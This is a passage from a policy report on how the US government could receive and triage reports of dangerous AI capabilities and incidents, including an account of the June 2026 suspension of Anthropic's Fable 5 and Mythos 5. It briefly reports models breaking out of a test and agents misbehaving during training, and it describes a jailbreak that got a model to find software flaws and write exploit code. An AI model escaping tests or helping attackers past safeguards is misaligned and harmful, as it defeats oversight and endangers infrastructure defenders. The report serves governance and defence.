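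*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes an incident reporting system that would also cover some capabilities. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The case might claim, for example, that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours, and a government agency could coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require developers to improve their security.

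Suppose an outside researcher showed that a released model could break into grid software. This would count as an incident even if nobody had been harmed, because it would contradict the developer's claim. Ortega borrows this approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies must report warning signs as well as accidents. The definition also gives the developer a more specific test for new findings than a phrase like "serious risk" would. However, the developer writes the claims, and vague claims are hard to weaken, so an agency would need to review the safety case before release for the definition to work.

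Ortega's regime applies only to publicly released models, though he says developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. This is a serious limitation. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so Ortega's rule would not have required a report about that model. In the power-grid example, the rule would have let the developer say nothing until it released the model.

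The Federation of American Scientists has published another plan, for a hub that would collect reports of AI incidents and "hazards", including dangerous capabilities. One office could sensibly receive both incident and capability reports, as long as the form distinguishes them. An incident may need a response that night, while a capability report usually requires longer work to check the result and prepare defences.

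### AI that helps build AI

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Developers would report whether they use AI this way and how extensively (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026).

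The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes reports modelled on those that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every quarter, a developer would report figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of its computing power that goes to autonomous AI research and the share of the AI's work that a person examines. If the amount of automation changed materially between filings, the developer would have four business days to report the change. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries about safety and oversight, and the government could not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone.

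This kind of work is singled out because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. Experts at a July 2025 CSET workshop concluded that it could cause major strategic surprise, though they disagreed about how likely that was. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that Congress require transparency about the risks, including incident reports.

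News that AI now does half of a company's research is useful to the coordinator, though not to a hospital, because the coordinator has to estimate how soon a rival will match a dangerous model. If the estimate was six months but several developers have just automated much of their research, grid operators may have less time than they thought.

The figures will need careful definitions, because a company might devote much of its computing power to AI agents that run routine software checks, while a much smaller share produces the important discoveries. Moran's bill would also require reports on this subject, but only when a model shows the ability "when unprompted". Engineers normally give a model instructions, so a lawyer could argue that most automated research falls outside the rule.

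### How soon a report is due

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York set very different deadlines, and the federal bills and proposals add several more.

| Rule or proposal | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
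| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| July FRONTIER Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Moran's bill | A dangerous capability, an incident or a near miss | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | A material change in the automation of AI research | 4 business days |
| Ortega | An event that weakens a safety claim about a released model | 24 hours |

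According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors started with California's 15-day reporting deadline in their discussion draft, then cut it to 72 hours. In the power-grid example, the utilities had two months to spare. A 15-day deadline could use up a quarter of that time, and a 72-hour deadline about a twentieth.

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than how soon it requires the report. Under California's law, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A successful test attack on a simulated grid wouldn't count, so the reporting deadline wouldn't apply to it. The law does require the largest developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and these might include the test result. According to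 Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

It is also harder to say when the reporting period should begin for a capability than for a break-in. A model might succeed once in 20 attempts on Monday and six times in 20 on Friday, after a tester improves the instructions. Moran's bill handles this fairly well. The seven days begin when the developer "reasonably believes" it has something to report, and the developer can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Even so, companies and officials may argue for years about what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody has settled which incidents companies must report.

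### What a form won't capture

A reporting form may miss some of the most useful information. For example, an engineer may notice that a model has become surprisingly good at something but have no test results to submit, because the company doesn't test for it.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommend that a government agency regularly interview employees at frontier developers, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. They also want a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, several employees realise that their company's new model threatens national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

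Interviews would cost much less than testing. If the coordinator spoke to three people a month at each of ten companies, it would hold 360 interviews a year. Employees may be guarded if their managers choose who is interviewed, so the coordinator should choose at least some of the interviewees. The coordinator would also hear from whistleblowers. A bill before the Senate would protect them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation was still urging senators to pass it in September.

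State governments will be another source once New York's law takes effect. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If the federal coordinator had access too, it could learn of incidents that companies had no federal duty to report.

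### Sorting reports by what someone should do

CISA sorts software flaws with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. An analyst answers a short series of questions about whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how badly it would affect essential services and the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions rather than a score.

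Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted an equivalent for AI capabilities but left its categories to be defined in a later process. The right-hand column below shows one way to adapt the existing categories.

| Decision | Software flaw | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Fix it on the normal schedule | File the report and compare it with the next one |
| Track* | Fix it on the normal schedule, but watch it closely | Retest when the developer changes the model or its tools |
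| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal | Have the lead agency check the result within days and prepare a warning |
| Act | Involve senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible | Warn defenders and ask the developer to restrict the model |

For AI, CISA's questions need to change as well as its categories. Under its version of SSVC, a flaw reaches Act only if attackers are already exploiting it. A capability report comes before any attack, so even the most serious one would never rank above Attend. The analyst should instead ask how soon an attacker could get the capability, and whether defenders can finish repairs before then.

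In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that an unreleased model got from an office network into the controls of a simulated water plant in three of ten attempts, without expert help. The company plans to release the model in 10 weeks. Water utilities would need 16 weeks to fix the weaknesses the model exploited, and the coordinator thinks the nearest rival is 26 weeks behind.

The possible harm is severe and an attacker wouldn't need much skill. But the evidence comes from one company, and its simulated plant had no active defences, so the coordinator chooses Attend. A week later, government testers get the same result against a plant with active defences. Release is now nine weeks away, and the utilities can't finish until seven weeks after that, so the coordinator moves the report to Act.

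The developer then agrees to give the model only to utilities and security firms until the repairs are done. The main danger is now the rival, which is 25 weeks away, so the utilities have nine weeks to spare. The coordinator can return the report to Attend, but would move it back to Act at once if someone stole the model.

"Stakeholder-specific" in the name means that different organisations can reach different decisions about the same report. The developer should treat this finding as Act from the first day, because it can restrict its own model immediately. A bank that has nothing to do with water might only track the finding.

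The weakest part of the method is the estimate of the rival's progress. If the rival were 12 weeks behind instead of 26, the utilities would be too late and the report would stay at Act. Analysts should therefore record a range of dates for when the rival could catch up, and use the early end when the harm would be severe.

### Whether 15 people could keep up

Kraprayoon and colleagues budgeted $8 million a year for an office that would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Three quarters of the money would pay for 15 staff at $400,000 each, and most of the rest would pay for computer systems. The budget works out to $80,000 per report if there are 100 reports and $8,000 if there are 1,000. If each person works 220 days a year, the staff would have 3,300 working days in total, enough to spend 33 days on each of 100 reports or about three days on each of 1,000.

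The 2024 proposal predicts that most early reports would come from five to ten companies that test their models roughly every quarter. If ten companies each test for five capabilities and send a report on each one every quarter, the office would get 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 reports a year, the low end of the range. It could then spend $40,000 and more than 16 working days on each report. That should be plenty, since many reports would presumably say that a model can't do anything alarming.

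Monthly testing would raise the total to 600 reports and cut the budget to about $13,000 per report. This would still be manageable, but the budget covers only sorting reports. Checking them would require separate funding for the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Institute for Progress and IAPS's playbook both call for Congress to provide that funding.

The number of reports from the public is harder to predict. Suppose independent researchers and whistleblowers send 800 a year, bringing the total to 1,000 with the companies' 200. If AI tools let people outside the companies write ten times as many, the total would rise to 8,200. Such an increase is quite plausible, because an AI model can produce a convincing account of a dangerous capability in minutes, whether or not the capability exists. Open-source maintainers have already faced a similar surge of AI-generated findings from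 Anthropic. With 8,200 reports, the office would have less than $1,000 and about three hours for each, including the urgent ones.

The CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material found online, has already had this problem on a much larger scale. The law requires online platforms to report such material when they become aware of it, and penalises them for failing to report but not for reporting too much. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the non-profit that runs the system, received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Grossman and colleagues at Stanford University found in 2024 that the volume overwhelmed police. They thought the deeper problem was that officers couldn't tell which reports would lead to a child in danger, partly because platforms often left important parts of the form blank.

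An AI office wouldn't get millions of reports, and if one of ten developers sent useless ones, an official could call the company about them. But developers would have a similar incentive to over-report. Moran's bill would allow a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a cautious lawyer would tell the company to report anything doubtful. The bill tells Commerce to describe clearly what companies must report, which would help if Commerce succeeds.

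The 2024 proposal suggested giving known developers and testers an electronic signature that would move their reports to the front of the queue. The coordinator could also separate routine quarterly results from urgent findings and reject any form that leaves out the release date or the evidence. Software could merge duplicates, as Gold Eagle's does. This filtering could leave a stranger's real discovery stuck behind thousands of machine-written reports. To reduce that risk, analysts could read a random sample of the unsigned reports every week and give a signature to anyone whose report proves sound.

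## Whether companies would be candid, and which agency they would trust

Sorting reports well won't help if developers withhold their worst findings. Even when the law requires a report, a developer decides how hard to test, how plainly to describe the result and how long to check it before concluding that there is something to report. A coordinator therefore needs companies to be more open than the law requires, and whether they are depends partly on which agency is asking.

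### What a developer has to weigh

A developer that shares a frightening test result can gain from it. Government testers may be able to confirm the result, and an intelligence agency may know whether anyone is trying to do what the model can do. Defenders can make repairs before the model launches, which lowers the chance of a disaster tied to the company. The company also earns some goodwill.

A company may hesitate to report a problem because the report might leak to attackers, or to a rival that would learn about its upcoming products. The report might also alarm customers and investors, or lead the government to delay the product. Keeping quiet is risky too, because an employee, an outside researcher or another company may find the same problem and report it first.

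An example with invented numbers shows how these risks could keep a company from reporting. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into power grids, and it values the help and goodwill from reporting at $40 million. It sees a 10% chance of a leak that would cost $100 million and a 20% chance that the government will suspend the launch, which would cost $300 million. The expected costs are $10 million and $60 million, so reporting is worth 40 − 10 − 60 = −$30 million. If the company says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it, at a cost of $150 million, so silence is worth −$15 million, which is $15 million better than reporting.

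Now suppose strict confidentiality would cut the chance of a leak to 2%, and a rule requiring officials to try narrower restrictions first would cut the chance of a suspension to 5%.

| Protection (invented figures, $ millions) | Value of reporting | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 − 10 − 60 = −30 | −15 |
| Confidentiality only | 40 − 2 − 60 = −22 | −15 |
| Limits on enforcement only | 40 − 10 − 15 = +15 | −15 |
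| Both | 40 − 2 − 15 = +23 | −15 |

Confidentiality alone doesn't persuade this company, because it fears the government more than a leak. A small developer whose main asset is a secret training method might fear a leak more. A higher risk of exposure would also persuade the company to report. Even with no protections, it would report if it thought the chance of exposure was above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing $150 million is an expected loss of $30 million, which is what it would lose by reporting.

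Managers also have motives that a calculation like this leaves out, such as not wanting anyone to die. But the money at stake keeps growing. Egan, Michaels and Withers argue in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Center for a New American Security, November 2025) that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the government already faces obstacles, and they expect it to become inadequate as openness gets more expensive.

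In the example, if the next model is worth ten times as much, a suspension would cost $3 billion, and reporting would be worth 40 − 2 − 150 = −$112 million even with both protections. The company would then report only if exposure had also become more costly. If that cost rose tenfold too, silence would be worth −$150 million and reporting would again be the better choice. The argument therefore holds only if the value of a launch grows faster than the risk of concealment. That seems likely in a voluntary system, where hiding a test result is often legal.

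Egan and colleagues would make sharing voluntary at first, but they want the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case that fails. They also want Congress to protect whistleblowers better. Having the plan ready might itself improve behaviour, since companies that dislike mandates would want the voluntary system to succeed. But it would also give these companies a reason to make the system look more successful than it is.

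A developer can also file a report late or reveal very little in it. Stan reported that in October 2026 the leaders of the White House task force warned AI companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. The warning makes delay riskier, but it could also worry a company that reports promptly and then can't fix the model. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so companies have to guess what counts as late.

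That month three agencies also published guidance on AI agents that misbehave during training or testing. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. The guidance covers near misses as well as incidents, but only when the agent did something nobody directed it to do. A hacking ability that a tester deliberately drew out wouldn't count, and apparently neither would a jailbreak, so a developer with the power-grid finding could follow the guidance fully without telling anyone.

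### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, US and British government testers and private testers tried to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

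Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes prompts that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Other companies had also sent warnings, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

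Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose sharing agreement covers jailbreaks, so a private channel already existed for a finding like this.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

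According to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name a danger without giving evidence for it.

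#### The legal tool

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the department's export-control bureau, impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first seeking public comment. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the part of the Act on emerging technologies, which Lutnick cited.

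Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible but doubted that it covered remote use. Someone in Berlin who types a question to a model on an American server receives only the answer, not the model itself. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A customer of Anthropic sued over the directive on 23 June.

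Export controls also affect developers unevenly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that models whose weights anyone can download have so far not been subject to these controls, because nobody can contain such a model after publication. A company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, is easier to punish.

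#### The argument over the danger

Anthropic said that the flaws shown in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code as Fable. If that is right, the jailbreak Amazon reported did not give Chinese hackers any capability they didn't already have.

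David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic ran those comparisons itself. They show that Amazon's examples were harmless, but not that the same trick could never unlock anything worse. The government, however, published no evidence that it could, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the danger. It is harder to judge what officials asked for before the letter, or how the company replied.

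Other developers couldn't easily tell whether the model had been taken down because of a test result or a political dispute. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the June controls.

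Four members of the House, two from each party, put many of these questions to Lutnick on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, who had evaluated the evidence, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies.

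#### How it ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

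According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they already held that view on 12 June, whoever decided to send the letter either hadn't asked them or had overruled them.

Lutnick's letter ending the controls recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

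### What each side took from it

Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and send them its threat reports before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. But it repeated that the government should block models only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

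The company began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or learn it.

Amazon's finding would apparently have scored low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, officials might have asked for a fix by the following week instead of a shutdown within 90 minutes.

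The government seems to have concluded that pressure worked. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" is striking because Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models only ten days before the suspension.

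In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the June letter had needed no interagency review. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the 2026 order, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer meant that companies could be penalized for staying out of the voluntary framework.

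Officials also pressed OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, the German broadcaster. By September, relations with Anthropic had improved so much that Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", explaining that the company had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

Other developers could conclude that letting the government test Fable before launch didn't protect Anthropic. Staying silent wouldn't have protected it either, because another company made the report. Cooperating afterwards did end the suspension. In terms of the invented example, the events of June raised both the chance of a suspension and the chance of exposure, so their effect on candour isn't obvious. Developers could plausibly respond by showing the government more models before release while writing down less about the weaknesses their own staff find. Officials might then mistake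 this extra access for more openness.

Rasser blames the lack of any trusted way to check a claim like Amazon's. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with proportionate emergency powers and protection from political interference. He answers fears that industry would capture such an agency by arguing that in June one company's unvalidated claims had already determined what the government did to another. Kessler disputes this, and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But the government hasn't published that evaluation, so other companies can't check his account, which is enough to make them wary.

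### The testing agreements

Developers already show their models to the government under voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. The centre has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

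Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. These provide for tests before release and for joint research, according to the announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover at least one developer, xAI, that is not part of the industry exchange.

Testing depends less on a company's candour than a written report does, and CAISSI's staff might notice something the developer missed. But a company can still choose not to take part, and a tester who has only a few weeks may never try the unusual combination of tools that alarmed the company's own engineers.

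NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. CAISSI leads the unclassified evaluations, while the NSA runs the classified ones. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a significant choice to give an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI.

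The June case showed how awkward it is that CAISSI and BIS belong to the same department. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable, he said that assessing models was the testing centre's job. CAISSI cannot punish anyone itself, but it works for a secretary who can, so a developer that shows it a weakness has to consider that the finding may be used to justify an export control.

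### Whom CAISSI answers to

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November 2026, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Both former officials spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

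CAISSI had no permanent leader either. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was its acting director. CAISSI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. A developer on good terms with the White House might welcome a centre that keeps awkward results quiet, while one on bad terms might fear that officials would use those results against it. A utility has reason to worry in either case, because it can't rely on a warning that somebody may have softened or exaggerated.

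The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists several items from CAISSI since August. These include the October guidance on incidents, an item on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Congress complained more narrowly in August that the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. Those reports would let outsiders check whether a developer's account of its own model was accurate.

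### Comparing the possible homes

An office that receives bad news from companies needs to understand it, know the people who send it, keep it secret, and resist pressure to misuse it. Independence here means both freedom from political interference and distance from anyone who could punish the company reporting it. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| Possible home | Expertise | Ties to industry | Independence | Security |
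|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export controls; relies on CAISSI to assess models | Knows exporters well, but suspended Anthropic's models | Weak: it can restrict a model without other agencies' consent | Used to handling company secrets |
| CAISSI | Testing AI models, with a small budget | Testing agreements with five leading developers | Weak: no permanent head, and reported White House supervision | Leads unclassified tests; needs partners for secret ones |
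| CISA | Cybersecurity and infrastructure, after deep staff cuts | Long experience with infrastructure operators; fewer links to AI developers | Moderate: it can't block models, but the White House has sidelined it | Used to handling unpatched flaws |
| Energy Department | Nuclear science, power systems and advanced computing | Tests Anthropic's models and works with utilities | Fairly good: it doesn't regulate AI developers, though it helps review export licences | Strong, especially at the national laboratories |
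| Treasury | Finance; relies on others for AI and cyber | Leads Gold Eagle; its secretary deals directly with AI companies | Weak: its political leaders can become involved in disputes, as in June | Used to confidential financial reports |
| ODNI | Intelligence about attackers, after losing nearly half its staff | New links through the task force | Weak: its director also leads the White House task force | Strong, though secrecy can delay warnings |
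| White House | Authority over other agencies, but few testers | Direct access to chief executives | None from the president | Can protect secrets, but staff leave with each president |

Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS in their 2024 memo, which was reasonable then because the bureau already received the reports that the 2023 order required. After June 2026, BIS is probably the agency that a developer has most reason to fear, and it is asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

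Egan and colleagues would make CAISSI the government's lead on AI risks and fund it adequately. Its technical knowledge and agreements with developers make it the natural place to receive findings about models. But they wrote before the centre lost two directors in a few months and before the June letter showed what the rest of its department could do. The centre would now need a director with a fixed term and a rule limiting what it may pass to BIS.

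CISA is a good candidate to handle cyber threats. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that called on the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would open a range of federal services to AI companies and give CISA a reason to build the relationships it lacks. But it wouldn't bring back the staff who left, and CISA has little to offer a company with a worrying result in biology.

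The Energy Department deserves more attention because it has secure laboratories and scientists used to handling dangerous knowledge, and it cannot take a model off the market. It had a formal say in ordinary export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter didn't need its agreement. Its main drawback is that its AI work concentrates on nuclear risks, so it would have to build up its contacts with hospitals and most other defenders.

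ODNI and the Treasury have useful information and influential allies, but both are now close to the political side of AI policy. The argument for an intelligence-led centre is that it would have secret information about attackers, but ODNI could give that information to another office without receiving company reports itself.

The White House has the most power to make other agencies act, so a grave finding should reach it quickly, but it is a poor place to send routine bad news. Emil Michael, whom the task force chose to build its reporting system, publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the dispute over military uses, as Rasser recounts. That would presumably make Anthropic's lawyers more cautious about how much detail to put in a report.

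Companies would have little confidence in any of these agencies without legal protections, and a new office would start with no reputation. A reasonable compromise is for CAISSI to receive findings about models, the Energy Department's laboratories to do the classified work, and CISA to receive cyber warnings directly. Developers would still have to believe that the Commerce Secretary couldn't suspend a model immediately after reading a candid report about it.

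### How to tell whether companies are holding back

Public disclosures are a poor measure of candour, because nobody can count the findings that companies kept secret. Anthropic told the government about Mythos and the visa applications, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. These cases show that companies sometimes report embarrassing findings, but not what share of them they report.

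An office could estimate what share of dangerous capabilities developers leave out by comparing their reports with a second source. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers report 30 dangerous capabilities in a year. Government testers separately find 20 in the same models, including 12 that the developers reported. The developers therefore reported 12 ÷ 20 = 60% of what the testers found. If they also reported 60% of all the dangerous capabilities in those models, the total is about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, so they left out roughly 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly.

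The method assumes that the two groups search independently. Both would probably start with the obvious dangers, so their findings would overlap too much and the estimate of the missing findings would be too low. The method also can't distinguish a developer that hid a capability from one that never noticed it. CAISI could make this comparison now for the developers whose models it tests, if they sent it their own findings in a form it could count.

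To show concealment, investigators would need evidence of what the company knew and when. Internal messages, test logs or an employee willing to talk could provide it. In the visa episode, for example, a late report would suggest concealment only if the company had known about the applications for some time. A law could require developers to record when they first noticed a problem, so that an auditor could measure how long they took to report it.

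Officials could cross-check developers' reports against other records. If a developer reported an incident to New York under the state's new law but not to the federal government, officials could see the omission. They could also look at who reports first. If outsiders such as Amazon's researchers kept finding serious weaknesses that developers had never mentioned, officials would have reason to ask the developers why. They would also have reason to question a company that reported nothing while others with similar models each reported a dozen problems.

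In September 2026, researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents, some involving government websites, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026). Many may turn out to be trivial or duplicates, so the total is not enough to judge whether companies would be candid. The useful figure would be the number of serious incidents that the companies had known about without telling the government or the owners of the websites.

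Officials could also use the June suspension as a rough test of whether fear of the government makes companies less candid. If it does, voluntary reports should have become fewer, later or vaguer after 12 June. Officials would have to allow for Anthropic's promise to share more and for the release of more capable models, both of which should have increased the number of reports. The clearest warning sign would be fewer reports from developers other than Anthropic.

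The fallback that Egan and colleagues propose depends on this kind of measurement, because someone has to decide when voluntary sharing has failed. Officials could set the standard in advance. For example, they might ask Congress to require reporting if developers failed to mention more than a quarter of the serious capabilities that government testers found. In the invented example, developers failed to mention 8 of 20, or 40%, so the voluntary system would have failed by that standard.

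## Working groups for specific threats

The coordinator's 15 staff might recognise that a reported finding about viruses was urgent, but they couldn't check it in a laboratory or tell hospitals how to prepare. The 2024 proposal therefore leaves the response to six working groups, one for each kind of threat. Each group would have a lead agency to run it and be accountable for its results.

Even checking a finding requires different people for different threats. CISA could confirm that a model can break into a power grid by repeating the test on a simulated network, which might take only days. Confirming that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus might take the government weeks in a secure laboratory. Only someone with access to nuclear secrets can judge whether a model has correctly answered a question about nuclear weapons.

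Each threat also has different defenders. A cyber finding concerns software makers and utilities, while a biological one concerns vaccine developers and the firms that make DNA to order. A single response office could hire specialists in all these fields but would spend years building relationships that other agencies already have.

### The model in critical infrastructure

The government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and banking, and assigns each a Sector Risk Management Agency. That agency studies the dangers to its sector and helps companies prepare for them. CISA does this for eight sectors, according to Johnson.

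Under the framework that Kraprayoon and colleagues copied, each sector also had two councils, one for companies and one for government agencies, which developed joint recommendations, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains. CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024) describes another council, where agencies decide by consensus who does what across the sectors.

The 2024 proposal keeps the lead agencies and the mixed membership but divides the work by threat instead of by industry. That suits AI better, because a model that can attack hospitals can probably attack banks too. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee criticizes the old councils for each looking mainly at its own industry, when a flaw in one cloud company's systems can hurt hospitals, pipelines and banks at once.

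The model broke down in March 2025, nine months after the proposal appeared, when Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, abolished the legal framework that let the councils meet officials in private. Her order also ended an advisory board on AI safety and security, according to JD Supra's *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. CISA told the councils' members that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name", but the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, didn't arrive until July 2026. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports more than a year without a formal framework. Anthropic announced Mythos during that gap, giving CISA and the utilities more to discuss than usual.

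The same could happen to AI working groups set up by executive order, but groups that Congress wrote into law would be harder to remove.

### The six groups and their leads

The proposal suggests a lead and a list of members for each group, and leaves the final choice to the president or Congress.

| Threat | Proposed lead | Other proposed members |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Energy, State and Defense departments; BIS |
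| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | HHS's disease-control, research and vaccine agencies; Homeland Security, State and Defense departments; BIS; a biosecurity advisory board |
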